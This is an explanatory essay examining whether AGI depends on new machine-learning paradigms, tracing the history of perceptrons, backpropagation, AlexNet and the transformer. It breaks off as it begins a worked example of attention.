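# Paradigm shifts in machine learning as the binding constraint on reaching AGI

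## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, and the companies that build them are investing heavily in computing power to improve them further. Some researchers think this approach will not reach AGI. They think AGI requires a discovery as large as the neural network or the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and that running experiments faster does not make such discoveries come sooner. If they are right, larger data centres and automated programmers will have little effect on when AGI arrives.

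### Neural networks and language models

A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modeled on brain cells and arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through, called a weight, then adds the results and passes on a new number. A training program sets the weights. The network makes a guess about an example, a formula measures the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the process, the network learns useful features that nobody specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges and deeper ones faces. A network's architecture is what its layers compute and how they connect. Most leading models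 now use the transformer, a 2017 architecture whose "attention" mechanism helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input.

A language model is a network that first learns to predict what comes next in a passage of text, adjusting after each prediction. This stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is adjusted towards whatever scores well. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way to work through a problem at length before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation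 when the model is used, and less from increasing the model's size.

The case for carrying on rests largely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to the resources that went into it. A simple one has the form

$$\text{error} = E + \frac{a}{C^{b}}$$

where $C$ is compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from past runs. The exponent $b$ tends to be small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11 per cent of the error above the floor, so the returns are steady but expensive. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, judge such laws highly predictive over a limited range, and they also note cases in which the simple versions break down.

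### Three propositions

The claim that AGI waits on a new paradigm runs together three things that need separate evidence:

1. Language-model methods will not reach AGI without a change comparable to the neural network or the transformer.
2. Faster experiments do not bring such changes sooner.
3. Such changes, and not compute or engineering, therefore set the date of AGI.

Knowing what language models can become would reveal very little about how large discoveries happen, and vice versa. Someone who expects scaling to suffice may grant that great ideas can't be hurried, since on that view AGI doesn't require a new one. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end may believe that more chips and more programmers would quickly produce a replacement. Both should reject proposition 3, but for opposite reasons.

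Critics of language models often argue only for proposition 1. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), for example, argues that scaling alone is unlikely to produce AGI because language models need vast amounts of data, while people learn from a few examples and generalise readily. That leaves open how long it would take to find what is missing. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes a fuller version of the claim in its slow scenario, where AGI requires "further breakthroughs, on the scale of transformers and reasoning models", and only one such breakthrough comes every few years.

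Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence and co-wrote several of the field's landmark papers, comes close to holding both premises. Speaking to Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also thought computers were now large enough that proving a new idea did not obviously require much more computing power. But in the 1990s, by his account, people had good ideas and lacked the machines to demonstrate them convincingly. Proposition 2 could therefore be true of one decade and false of another, which makes it risky to argue from any single breakthrough to the next.

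Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, takes almost the opposite position. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports his claim that AI already has the intelligence to surpass people in every area, and that it still lacks only specialist knowledge, infrastructure and experiments. Wang drew this conclusion from a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic said in November 2026 that he had found the proof with the help of the company's model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking it, and Meta has a large stake in whether Wang is right. Even a correct proof would be direct evidence only about AI's ability in mathematics, and indirect evidence about its ability to invent new kinds of AI.

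A binding constraint is the input whose shortage determines when a result is achieved, so adding more of any other input hardly brings the date forward. Suppose a family cannot move into a new house until an inspector approves the wiring in June, and the painting takes a week. Hiring twice as many painters would not let the family move in sooner. But if the inspector comes in March, before the painters have started, the painting becomes the constraint.

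Something similar could happen with AGI. Even if it needs a new idea that experiments do not hasten, the idea might arrive early and leave everyone waiting for chips. Proposition 3 therefore holds only if both of the others hold and the idea comes last. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related point in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer a wait has lasted, the longer it should be expected to continue. In its usual form, if $a$ years have gone by since the last advance of a given size, the chance of waiting more than $t$ further years is $a/(a+t)$. The transformer is nine years old, which gives even odds of an equally large advance within the next nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches one in four after about five years.

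These numbers deserve little weight, because the rule derives a probability from one elapsed interval and uses no information about why breakthroughs happen. But Alexander is surely right that "AGI needs a new paradigm" and "AGI is far away" are different claims.

### What experiment speed consists of

Experiment speed is the number of informative experiments a research group can finish in a given time. It depends on how long one run takes, how many runs the group's compute allows, and how much labour each run needs. Suppose a laboratory has ten people, and each run takes one person two weeks to prepare and interpret. They have time for about 260 runs a year. If their chips can handle only 100, an AI assistant that halves the labour per run will not increase the number of runs they can finish.

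The length of each run is a separate limit. If a run takes a month and each design depends on the last result, a laboratory can complete at most twelve rounds a year, however many chips or assistants it has. Automated programmers relieve the shortage of labour, but they help with compute and run length only indirectly, for instance by writing more efficient code or designing smaller tests.

The word "informative" also matters, because a small experiment can mislead. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving change to the transformer from 2019. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits were not apparent until models grew. By contrast, layer normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, already sped up the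 much smaller networks of 2016 and remains in use. If the next large idea behaves like multi-query attention, a laboratory could run thousands of small experiments and miss it. Compute would then limit the discovery, contrary to proposition 2.

Belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a web of related facts, is one of the cases on the other side. It became known through Judea Pearl's work of 1982, although a 1960s mainframe could have run the arithmetic. Robert Gallager had published the same procedure in 1962 as a way to correct errors in transmitted messages, but Radford Neal recognised only in 1996 that the two methods were the same. More experiments would have helped little, but reading widely across fields might have helped. AI could speed up discovery through such reading, and proposition 2 does not rule this out because it concerns only experiments.

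### Paradigms, and a ladder of changes

The term "paradigm" comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists in normal times solve puzzles within a shared body of theory, instruments and values, and they model their work on admired examples such as Newton's *Principia*. Kuhn used "paradigm" for both the examples and the whole shared body, which he later named a disciplinary matrix. Scientists ignore or explain away anomalies, or results that do not fit, for as long as they can. When enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the framework and the field enters a crisis, which ends in a revolution if a rival framework wins. The new framework may fail to explain some things that the old one explained. Margaret Masterman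 complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" in many different ways, and he added a postscript to the book in 1970 partly in reply.

Machine learning researchers use the word "paradigm" even more loosely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three paradigms in the history of natural language processing: symbolic rules, statistics and neural networks. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) gives a different sequence, from expert systems through machine learning and deep learning to large pretrained models. By the first list, the transformer was not a paradigm shift, because the networks it displaced were also neural. For the question of AGI, a paradigm shift can usefully mean a change in the basic method that makes earlier methods obsolete for the main problems. People can still disagree about what qualifies, so it helps to ask how far up the following ladder someone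 thinks the field must go.

| Size of change | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tweak | A detail within the existing method | Layer normalisation; multi-query attention |
| Added part | The language model stays and gains a component or a stage of training | A lasting memory; the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models |
| New architecture | The plan of the network, which may still learn by predicting text | The move to the transformer from the LSTM, an earlier network that read text one step at a time |
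| New learning principle | What the network learns from, or how it learns | Learning by acting in simulated worlds; lasting learning during use |
| Leaving neural networks | The foundation of the whole system | Explicit symbols and rules in place of learned weights |

People who agree that a new paradigm is necessary can disagree about how much has to change. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants systems that learn a model of the world, and *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) classes this as a change to the base itself. The paper itself proposes adding a coordination layer on top of the existing base. According to Alexander in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun still expects the first AGI to use deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else, which would be a partial move away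 from deep learning.

Sutskever is a less obvious case. He expects "value functions", which estimate midway through a task how well it is going, to make reinforcement learning more efficient. But he told Patel that anything they achieve can be done without them, only more slowly, so by his own description they are an added part. He considers the fundamental defect to be that models generalise far worse than people, and he suspects that some undiscovered principle of learning explains the difference.

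How strong a claim proposition 1 is depends on the choice of rung. If the step to reasoning models counts as a paradigm shift, the field produced one as recently as 2024, and a forecast that it needs another is fairly modest. If only something like the original move to neural networks counts, the claim is much stronger, and there are very few precedents for estimating how long the next shift will take.

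"LLM" and "transformer" also name different things. An LLM is a model that learned first to predict text, whatever its architecture, and LSTMs did this before the transformer existed. A transformer is a network architecture that developers also use to recognise images and speech. An objection to learning from text therefore does not apply to a transformer that learns by controlling a robot, and an objection to how transformers handle memory does not rule out a language model with another architecture.

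### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI also vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) defines it mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, much as OpenAI's founding charter does. Surveys have asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and about the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. In a 2023 survey that asked about both, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. Sarma and colleagues add that a change of wording within one definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

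Sutskever objects to the usual idea of AGI as a finished product. He told Patel that a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He would rather build something like an exceptionally able fifteen-year-old who can be sent out to learn any job. The choice of standard matters for proposition 1 because developers might meet RAND's economic standard one occupation at a time, by training language models for each kind of work, without any new principle. A standard that requires quick and lasting learning on the job is much harder for current methods to meet.

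A third approach starts from what general intelligence must contain rather than from a list of tasks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better scores on existing tests are no evidence that a system meets these structural requirements, because the tests do not cover all of them. This may well be correct, but a sceptic who argues this way ought to name in advance some result that would count against the claim. Otherwise, no performance by a language model could ever count against it.

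### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Many predictions of very rapid progress begin with AI systems taking over AI research. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which better systems speed up research, and the research yields better systems and more copies of them, so that growth could in principle be faster than exponential until some bottleneck slows it. Such predictions assume that faster research will supply whatever is still missing. That is reasonable if the missing pieces are tweaks and added parts. But if AGI needs a new learning principle, automated laboratories might produce small improvements at five times the old rate without finding it. The problem may even be circular, if machines cannot originate new learning principles until someone discovers the one that would enable them to do so.

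*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) presents a gloomier version, in which true paradigm shifts become rarer under AI-driven science because the systems doing the research work within existing frameworks. This is still a conjecture, and the systems' abilities are changing quickly. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and several other results within ten days in November 2026. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Choosing the problem and the initial strategy is probably the part of research closest to inventing a new method, so a defender of proposition 2 can still point to the human role.

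## Neural networks: what held them back from 1958 to 2012

The neural network is the usual example of a discovery that changed the whole field of AI, and its history is long enough to show what holds such discoveries back. Frank Rosenblatt built a learning machine in the late 1950s, yet most computer vision researchers took up neural networks only after 2012. Five things could have been scarce in between: the idea itself, compute, data, practical knowledge of how to train a network, and the willingness of researchers and funders to try. Proposition 2, that faster experiments do not bring large changes sooner, fits the 1960s well but the years after 1986 badly.

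### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, described the perceptron in 1958. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from an AI news site, the New York Times expected the machine's descendants to walk, talk and be conscious. In its simplest form, a perceptron is a single unit that outputs 1 if its inputs $x_i$, weighted by $w_i$, add up to more than a threshold $\theta$:

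$$\sum_i w_i x_i > \theta$$

A learning rule adjusts a network's weights after a wrong answer to bring its output closer to the right one. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights performs the task, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes his Mark I machine, which had a 20-by-20 grid of inputs, 512 intermediate units and eight outputs. The rule could adjust only the weights on the connections to the outputs.

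For some simple tasks, no such setting exists. One is exclusive-or, in which a perceptron with two inputs should output 1 when exactly one of them is on. Each input must trigger the output alone, so $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. The output must be 0 when both inputs are off, so $\theta$ cannot be negative. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \geq \theta$, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

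A network can compute exclusive-or if it has an extra unit between the inputs and the output. This unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends a strong negative signal that cancels them. Researchers knew this at the time, and J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example in a 1961 review. They could choose the weights of such a network by hand, but they had no dependable rule for training a network with two adjustable layers.

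Bernard Widrow, whose group at Stanford University built similar machines, told Olazaran that his group tried again and again to train multilayer networks and that he could not imagine how to do it. Charles Rosen, who led a third group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), called the problem critical and said everybody knew about it. Rosenblatt classed it as a theoretical question, although he expected simulations to offer some insight.

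This is the best evidence for proposition 2 in the history of neural networks. The researchers knew what they needed and had machines to experiment on, but they failed for years. In hindsight, much of the difficulty lay in the units. To improve a weight by small steps, a learning rule must use the effect of a slight change in that weight on the error. If a unit is either on or off, a slight change usually has no effect, because the output changes only when the total crosses the threshold. Every small change has a measurable effect if the output rises smoothly instead. More experiments with on-off units would probably not have revealed this.

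Money was short too. Marvin Denicoff of the US Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main supporter, recalled that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to give. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but Rosenblatt never obtained that much. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding at the naval office, thought a large machine would have been pointless anyway. He may have been biased, since his office had not paid for one, but the failures at Stanford and SRI suggest he was right.

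### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of perceptrons. Their theorems were narrower than the usual account suggests. In that account, which IISc's *The Perceptron* (2026) repeats, their critique triggered the first "AI winter", a long period of little interest and funding.

Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons, networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and limited each intermediate unit to signals from a small part of the picture. They proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether a picture contains an odd or even number of black squares unless at least one unit receives the whole picture. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, the units must receive more inputs as the picture grows.

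Their argument about connected figures is short when each unit covers only a small circle. Take a long figure that is in two pieces. A change at the left end would join the pieces, and so would a change at the right end, but making both changes would leave the figure in two pieces again. No unit covers both ends. Let $S$ be the perceptron's total for the original figure, minus the threshold. It must not be positive, because the figure is disconnected. If the left-hand change adds $a$ and the right-hand change adds $b$, the perceptron needs

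$$S + a > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad S + b > 0$$

Both $a$ and $b$ must therefore be positive, so $S + a + b$ is positive too. The perceptron then wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected. Exclusive-or leads to the same contradiction.

The theorems did not cover networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks would be "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that enthusiasts had never regarded the simple perceptron as more than a first step. He added that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. Widrow thought the book was good mathematics about machines that his group had already left behind.

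The dates also weaken the usual story. According to Olazaran, Widrow's group had moved on to adaptive antennas and telephone filters by the mid-1960s, where its learning rule worked very well. The SRI group gave up neural networks around 1966, when its money ran out, and turned to a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs. Of these three groups, only Rosenblatt's was still working on perceptrons when the book appeared, and he died in a boating accident in 1971. According to The Open University, the cuts that followed reached almost every part of AI that relied on US government money, not just perceptrons.

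Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that people came to believe neural networks had failed for good because symbolic AI was gaining institutions, funding and authority. This is persuasive for multilayer networks, about which Minsky and Papert had only a hunch. But in his thesis he also denies that their case was intrinsically better than their opponents', which understates how badly the opponents were stuck. A researcher quoted in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* explains it more simply: nobody could work out how to train multilayer networks. A funder who asked about this in 1969 would have heard no good answer. As researchers left the field, fewer people remained to look for a training method.

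### The repeated discovery of backpropagation

The missing method was backpropagation, which calculates how the error depends on every weight in a multilayer network. It begins with the error at the output and works backwards. Let $\delta_k$ be the rate at which the error changes with the total input to unit $k$. For a unit $j$ in the layer before,

$$\delta_j = f'(a_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

where $a_j$ is the total input to unit $j$, $f'$ is the slope of the smooth function that turns this input into an output, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of the connection from $j$ to $k$. A hidden unit's effect on the error is thus the sum of its effects through all the units it feeds. Multiplying $\delta_j$ by the signal on an incoming connection gives the effect of that connection's weight. One pass forwards and one pass backwards are enough for every weight in the network.

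The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to change each weight slightly and run the network again, which for 60 million weights means 60 million runs per adjustment. *Calculus on Computational Graphs* puts the speedup from backpropagation at up to ten million times for modern networks, the difference between a week of training and 200,000 years. Computers that double in speed every two years would need about 46 years to match the gain from this one idea.

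Researchers discovered backpropagation repeatedly. Control engineers of the 1950s used closely related methods, and Liu, in *Backstory of Backpropagation*, argues that a slight generalisation would have given them the whole algorithm. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, found the general technique in 1970 while working on rounding errors. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that the idea came to Linnainmaa in a Copenhagen park. Linnainmaa described it in a master's thesis in Finnish, which he never published.

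Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, had the backpropagation method by about 1971 and wanted to use it for neural networks. He told Olazaran that he explained to Minsky how units with smooth outputs would get around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. By his account, Minsky replied that every neural modeller knew neurons were on-off devices. Harvard did not consider the method sufficient for a doctorate, so Werbos applied it to political forecasting in his 1974 thesis and made only some remarks about neural networks. In the early 1980s he asked a research director, Charles Smith, for money to try it on multilayer perceptrons. Werbos recalled Smith saying that the idea was workable but that Werbos, a civil servant, was the wrong person.

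Werbos had a claim to priority to defend and was recalling conversations from up to twenty years earlier. But Minsky brought up the episode himself when Olazaran interviewed him, and confirmed that he had thought the method impractical. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version in 1986, and *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) credits mainly Rumelhart's work with making backpropagation popular.

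From about 1970 to 1986, the field had the idea but was unwilling to try it. It is less clear whether researchers also lacked the compute, and even the two critics, Minsky and Papert, disagreed. Papert (1988) wrote that researchers could easily have run the celebrated demonstrations of the 1980s in 1970, because those demonstrations needed only small computers. Minsky told Olazaran that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, since the method typically took 100,000 repetitions.

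In a LessWrong discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy*, a commenter estimated that TD-Gammon, a backgammon-playing network of the 1990s, took about $2\times10^{13}$ operations to train. A computer doing a million operations per second would need about 230 days for this. A rich laboratory might have managed one such run in 1970, but hardly the many failed runs that usually come before a success. A computer engineer in the same discussion argued that special hardware for neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. However, a computer of 1970 could certainly have trained a network to learn exclusive-or, which takes only a handful of weights, and this would have answered the most famous objection to neural networks.

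Cheaper computing might still have helped, because people need less persuasion to test an odd idea when the test costs almost nothing. But Werbos had the method and had used it on real data, and neural network research went on without it. The field mainly lacked people who were willing to listen and knew what to do with the idea, so Proposition 2 fits this period fairly well.

### The missing compute after 1986

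After 1986 backpropagation was famous and many researchers were keen to use it, yet neural networks took another quarter of a century to win over the field. Another important idea, the convolutional network, was already available. Rosenblatt's perceptron could learn to recognise a square on the left of a picture and then fail to recognise the same square on the right. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so what it learns about one part of a picture works everywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima developed networks of this kind around 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one by backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits.

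In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) calls what followed "the lost decades" and attributes the delay largely to hardware. An idea wins the hardware lottery, in her sense, when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors were good at running complicated instructions in sequence, and all their data had to pass through a narrow channel from memory. Neural networks instead need a great many simple multiplications and additions, most of which can be done in parallel.

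Engineers tried to build machines better suited to neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. Some, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited the programming languages of symbolic AI better. Others were promising, but without a mass market their makers could not afford to keep improving them. The standard AI languages, LISP and Prolog, were also a poor fit because they were designed for logic, so most neural network researchers wrote low-level code until better tools appeared in the 1990s and 2000s.

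The size of the shortage becomes clear when one compares LeCun's network with AlexNet, the convolutional network that changed most researchers' minds in 2012.

| | LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten handwritten digits | 1,000 categories of photograph |
| Training images | About 7,300 | 1.2 million |
| Adjustable weights | About 10,000 | 60 million |
| Hardware | One workstation | Two graphics cards |
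| Training time | About three days | Five to six days |

Both groups waited less than a week for a result. What had changed was how much a computer could do in that time.

Suppose someone had tried to train AlexNet in 1990. The training program went through 1.2 million images about 90 times. One image takes roughly 1.5 billion operations on the way forwards and about twice as many on the way back, or 4.5 billion in all. The total is

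$$1.2\times10^{6} \times 90 \times 4.5\times10^{9} \approx 5\times10^{17} \text{ operations}$$

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* arrived at nearly the same figure. A workstation of about 1990 might, on a generous estimate, have managed $10^8$ operations per second, so the run would have taken

$$\frac{5\times10^{17}}{10^{8}} = 5\times10^{9} \text{ seconds} \approx 160 \text{ years}$$

Fifty workstations sharing the work perfectly would have needed more than three years for one training run, and more than sixty years if the researchers had needed twenty runs to get the design right. If computer speed had doubled every two years, one computer could have finished a run in a year by about 2005 and in a week by about 2016.

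Lack of compute slowed research on neural networks and also hid the best reason for doing it. The tasks researchers had enough compute to attempt were often ones on which neural networks had no decisive advantage. LeCun's digit readers worked well, but as the engineer in the LessWrong discussion pointed out, other methods could already read printed characters. Even a cleverer small network might therefore not have persuaded the field sooner. Multi-query attention similarly showed little benefit in small models.

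### Graphics chips, ImageNet and AlexNet

Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games, eased the shortage of computing power. A GPU performs the same simple calculation on many parts of a picture at once, which is close to what a neural network needs. Researchers were experimenting with neural networks on GPUs by 2004. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that training was up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. Hooker gives a later example, in which Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 for a network that recognised cats, and another team performed the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs.

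In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland came close to directly testing what neural networks had lacked. They trained a plain multilayer network, without convolution, to read handwritten digits, using essentially the same backpropagation method as in 1986. With a GPU, a large network and many distorted copies of the training images, they reduced the error rate to 0.35 per cent.

Data was also scarce until 2009, when Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. By 2012 it held more than 15 million photographs, labelled by people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. AlexNet had 60 million weights, enough to memorise a small collection, so it would have made little sense without one this large.

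*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, which was trained on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with three gigabytes of memory each. Entries in the 2012 ImageNet contest made up to five guesses about each photograph, and the error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The AlexNet entry had an error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. It averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the larger ImageNet collection. A single network had an error of 18.2 per cent, still eight points lower than the runner-up's.

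Know-how made a difference as well. Krizhevsky and colleagues used units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. A smaller test network with these units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with the traditional S-shaped units. They also used dropout, which switches off half the units in some layers at random during each training step so that the network relies less on particular combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, so it was only useful to people with compute to spare.

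Researchers could buy suitable GPUs several years before 2012, so compute alone does not explain the exact date. The wait for ImageNet and the work of writing fast GPU code probably account for much of the final delay. But Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and the training time they would tolerate were the main limits on their network's size, and they expected better results from faster GPUs and larger datasets alone. Their result then made the wider field willing to pursue neural networks.

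### What the case means for proposition 2

If experiment speed includes hardware, the years from 1986 to 2012 are strong evidence against proposition 2. The main ideas were known and people wanted to use them. With computers ten thousand times faster, the change would very probably have come many years earlier, especially if someone had also collected the photographs.

Faster labour alone would have helped much less. An automated programmer in 1990 could have written excellent training code and still had to wait decades. By 2008 it could have saved significant time by writing GPU code or perhaps helping to label photographs. Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research depend on which of these situations the field is in.

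Gamers paid for the development of GPUs, and the benefit to neural network research was an accident. Defenders of proposition 2 can therefore answer that the case does not show that a field can speed up its own discoveries by spending more on experiments. This is a fair point about planning, but the case still counts against the proposition, because a chip speeds up an experiment regardless of who paid for its development. The point matters more for the future. Companies now design chips specifically for neural networks, so the shortage of 1990 may not recur, which fits Sutskever's view that ideas are now the scarcer input.

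Defenders can also say that closed-minded researchers neglected the ideas, and that hardware gets the credit for ending the resulting delay. This explains the years when Werbos could find no audience well, but it explains the years after 1986 less well. If researchers had embraced backpropagation in 1971, they would have had fifteen more years to improve it, but AlexNet would still have taken 160 years to train on a 1990 workstation.

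How much hardware held back the paradigm shift depends on whether the shift was the invention of backpropagation or the moment in 2012 when neural networks made the earlier methods of computer vision obsolete. Hardware did little to hasten the invention of backpropagation, but the 2012 shift was delayed largely by a lack of compute. The 2012 shift is more relevant to AGI, because an idea that nobody can yet use would not produce a working system.

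### The bitter lesson and Moravec's argument

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees the same pattern throughout the history of AI. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues, in Transformer's summary, that general, brute-force computation usually works better than attempts to recreate human thinking. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Similarly, in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in human knowledge helped at first, then held progress back until a method that could use more computation overtook it. Sutton thinks researchers repeat the mistake because they plan for the computers they have, although computing becomes far cheaper within a career.

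The roboticist Hans Moravec had already made a more literal argument about hardware, notably in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to match the human retina, and about 100,000 times as many to match the whole brain. But from 1960 to 1990, by his reckoning, a typical AI program had only about a million per second, because as hardware improved, laboratories bought cheaper computers and more of them. If one instruction counts as one operation, training AlexNet at that speed would have taken about 16,000 years. On this view, slow hardware is enough to explain the slow progress of those decades.

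Moravec's thirty years of stagnant computing power include nearly all the years when neural networks were out of favour, which fits his argument. But in those years funders also preferred symbolic AI and Werbos could not get others to consider his ideas, so the history alone cannot show how much each factor held neural networks back.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that a convolutional network has human knowledge built into it, namely that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. People also designed the network and labelled its training data, so they were still applying their ingenuity, but to different tasks. Brooks is correct, but his point only qualifies Sutton's argument, because such a network contains far less human knowledge than the hand-designed systems it replaced.

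A more serious limitation here is that Sutton's bitter lesson concerns which methods win in the end, not how long it takes to find a method that can use the available computation. Backpropagation is the kind of general method Sutton favors, yet three groups failed to find it in the 1960s while computers steadily improved. Someone could therefore fully accept the bitter lesson and still believe that reaching AGI depends on a new idea.

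Hooker's argument also supports the sceptics of scaling in one respect. She admits it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware, and the ideas that failed for good because of hardware are mostly forgotten. Her main worry is that as manufacturers fit their chips more closely to today's neural networks, unusual designs will become relatively more expensive to test. Capsule networks, for example, which Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2017 to correct some weaknesses of convolutional networks, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and other specialised chips.

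*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends this worry to the transformer, which may keep its lead over alternatives partly because engineers have optimised hardware for it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing software for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, which creates a market for them. But a new generation of chips takes years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, and few people will pay for one to test an unproven idea. A laboratory might therefore run ten times as many transformer experiments as before and still be slow to test possible replacements.

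## The transformer: what its invention took

The transformer is probably a better guide to the next large discovery than the early history of neural networks. By 2017 researchers had fast graphics chips, large collections of text and little doubt that neural networks worked, so most of the shortages that delayed AlexNet were gone. A team of eight at Google trained the smaller of its two main models in twelve hours on one machine, but only after a great deal of trial and error, and most of the parts came from other people's experiments. The short training time is therefore weaker evidence for proposition 2 than it seems, even though a twelve-hour experiment can hardly delay a discovery for years.

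### Reading one word at a time

Before the transformer, the leading language systems were recurrent neural networks, and the LSTM was the most successful kind. A recurrent network goes through a sentence in order and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At position $t$ it calculates

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ represents the current word and $h_{t-1}$ is the summary of everything before it. The network cannot start on the fiftieth summary until it has finished the forty-ninth. Within a sentence, a graphics chip's capacity for parallel work therefore helps little.

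Engineers partly got around this by training on many sentences at once. But *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, pointed out that fewer sentences fit in memory as they get longer. Distance was also a problem. For the first word to affect the fiftieth, information about it had to survive forty-nine updates. LSTMs preserved this information better than earlier recurrent networks did, though Jakob Uszkoreit, who started the transformer project, later called the methods of the time Band-Aids.

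Researchers already knew that sequential processing was a bottleneck. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a review that appeared two months after the transformer paper, lists it among the bottlenecks of earlier systems. Other teams had already tried to remove it with convolutional networks, which process all positions at once. In two of these systems, ByteNet and ConvS2S, the number of operations needed to connect two words still grew with the distance between them.

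### How attention works

Attention lets each word take information directly from any other word, however far away. For each word, the network uses weights learned in training to calculate three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes the information to look for in other words, the key describes the information available from the word, and the value is the information that other words receive from it.

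In the sentence "Mary hurt herself", the query for "herself" might be $(2, 1, 0, 1)$. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one a transformer performs.

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
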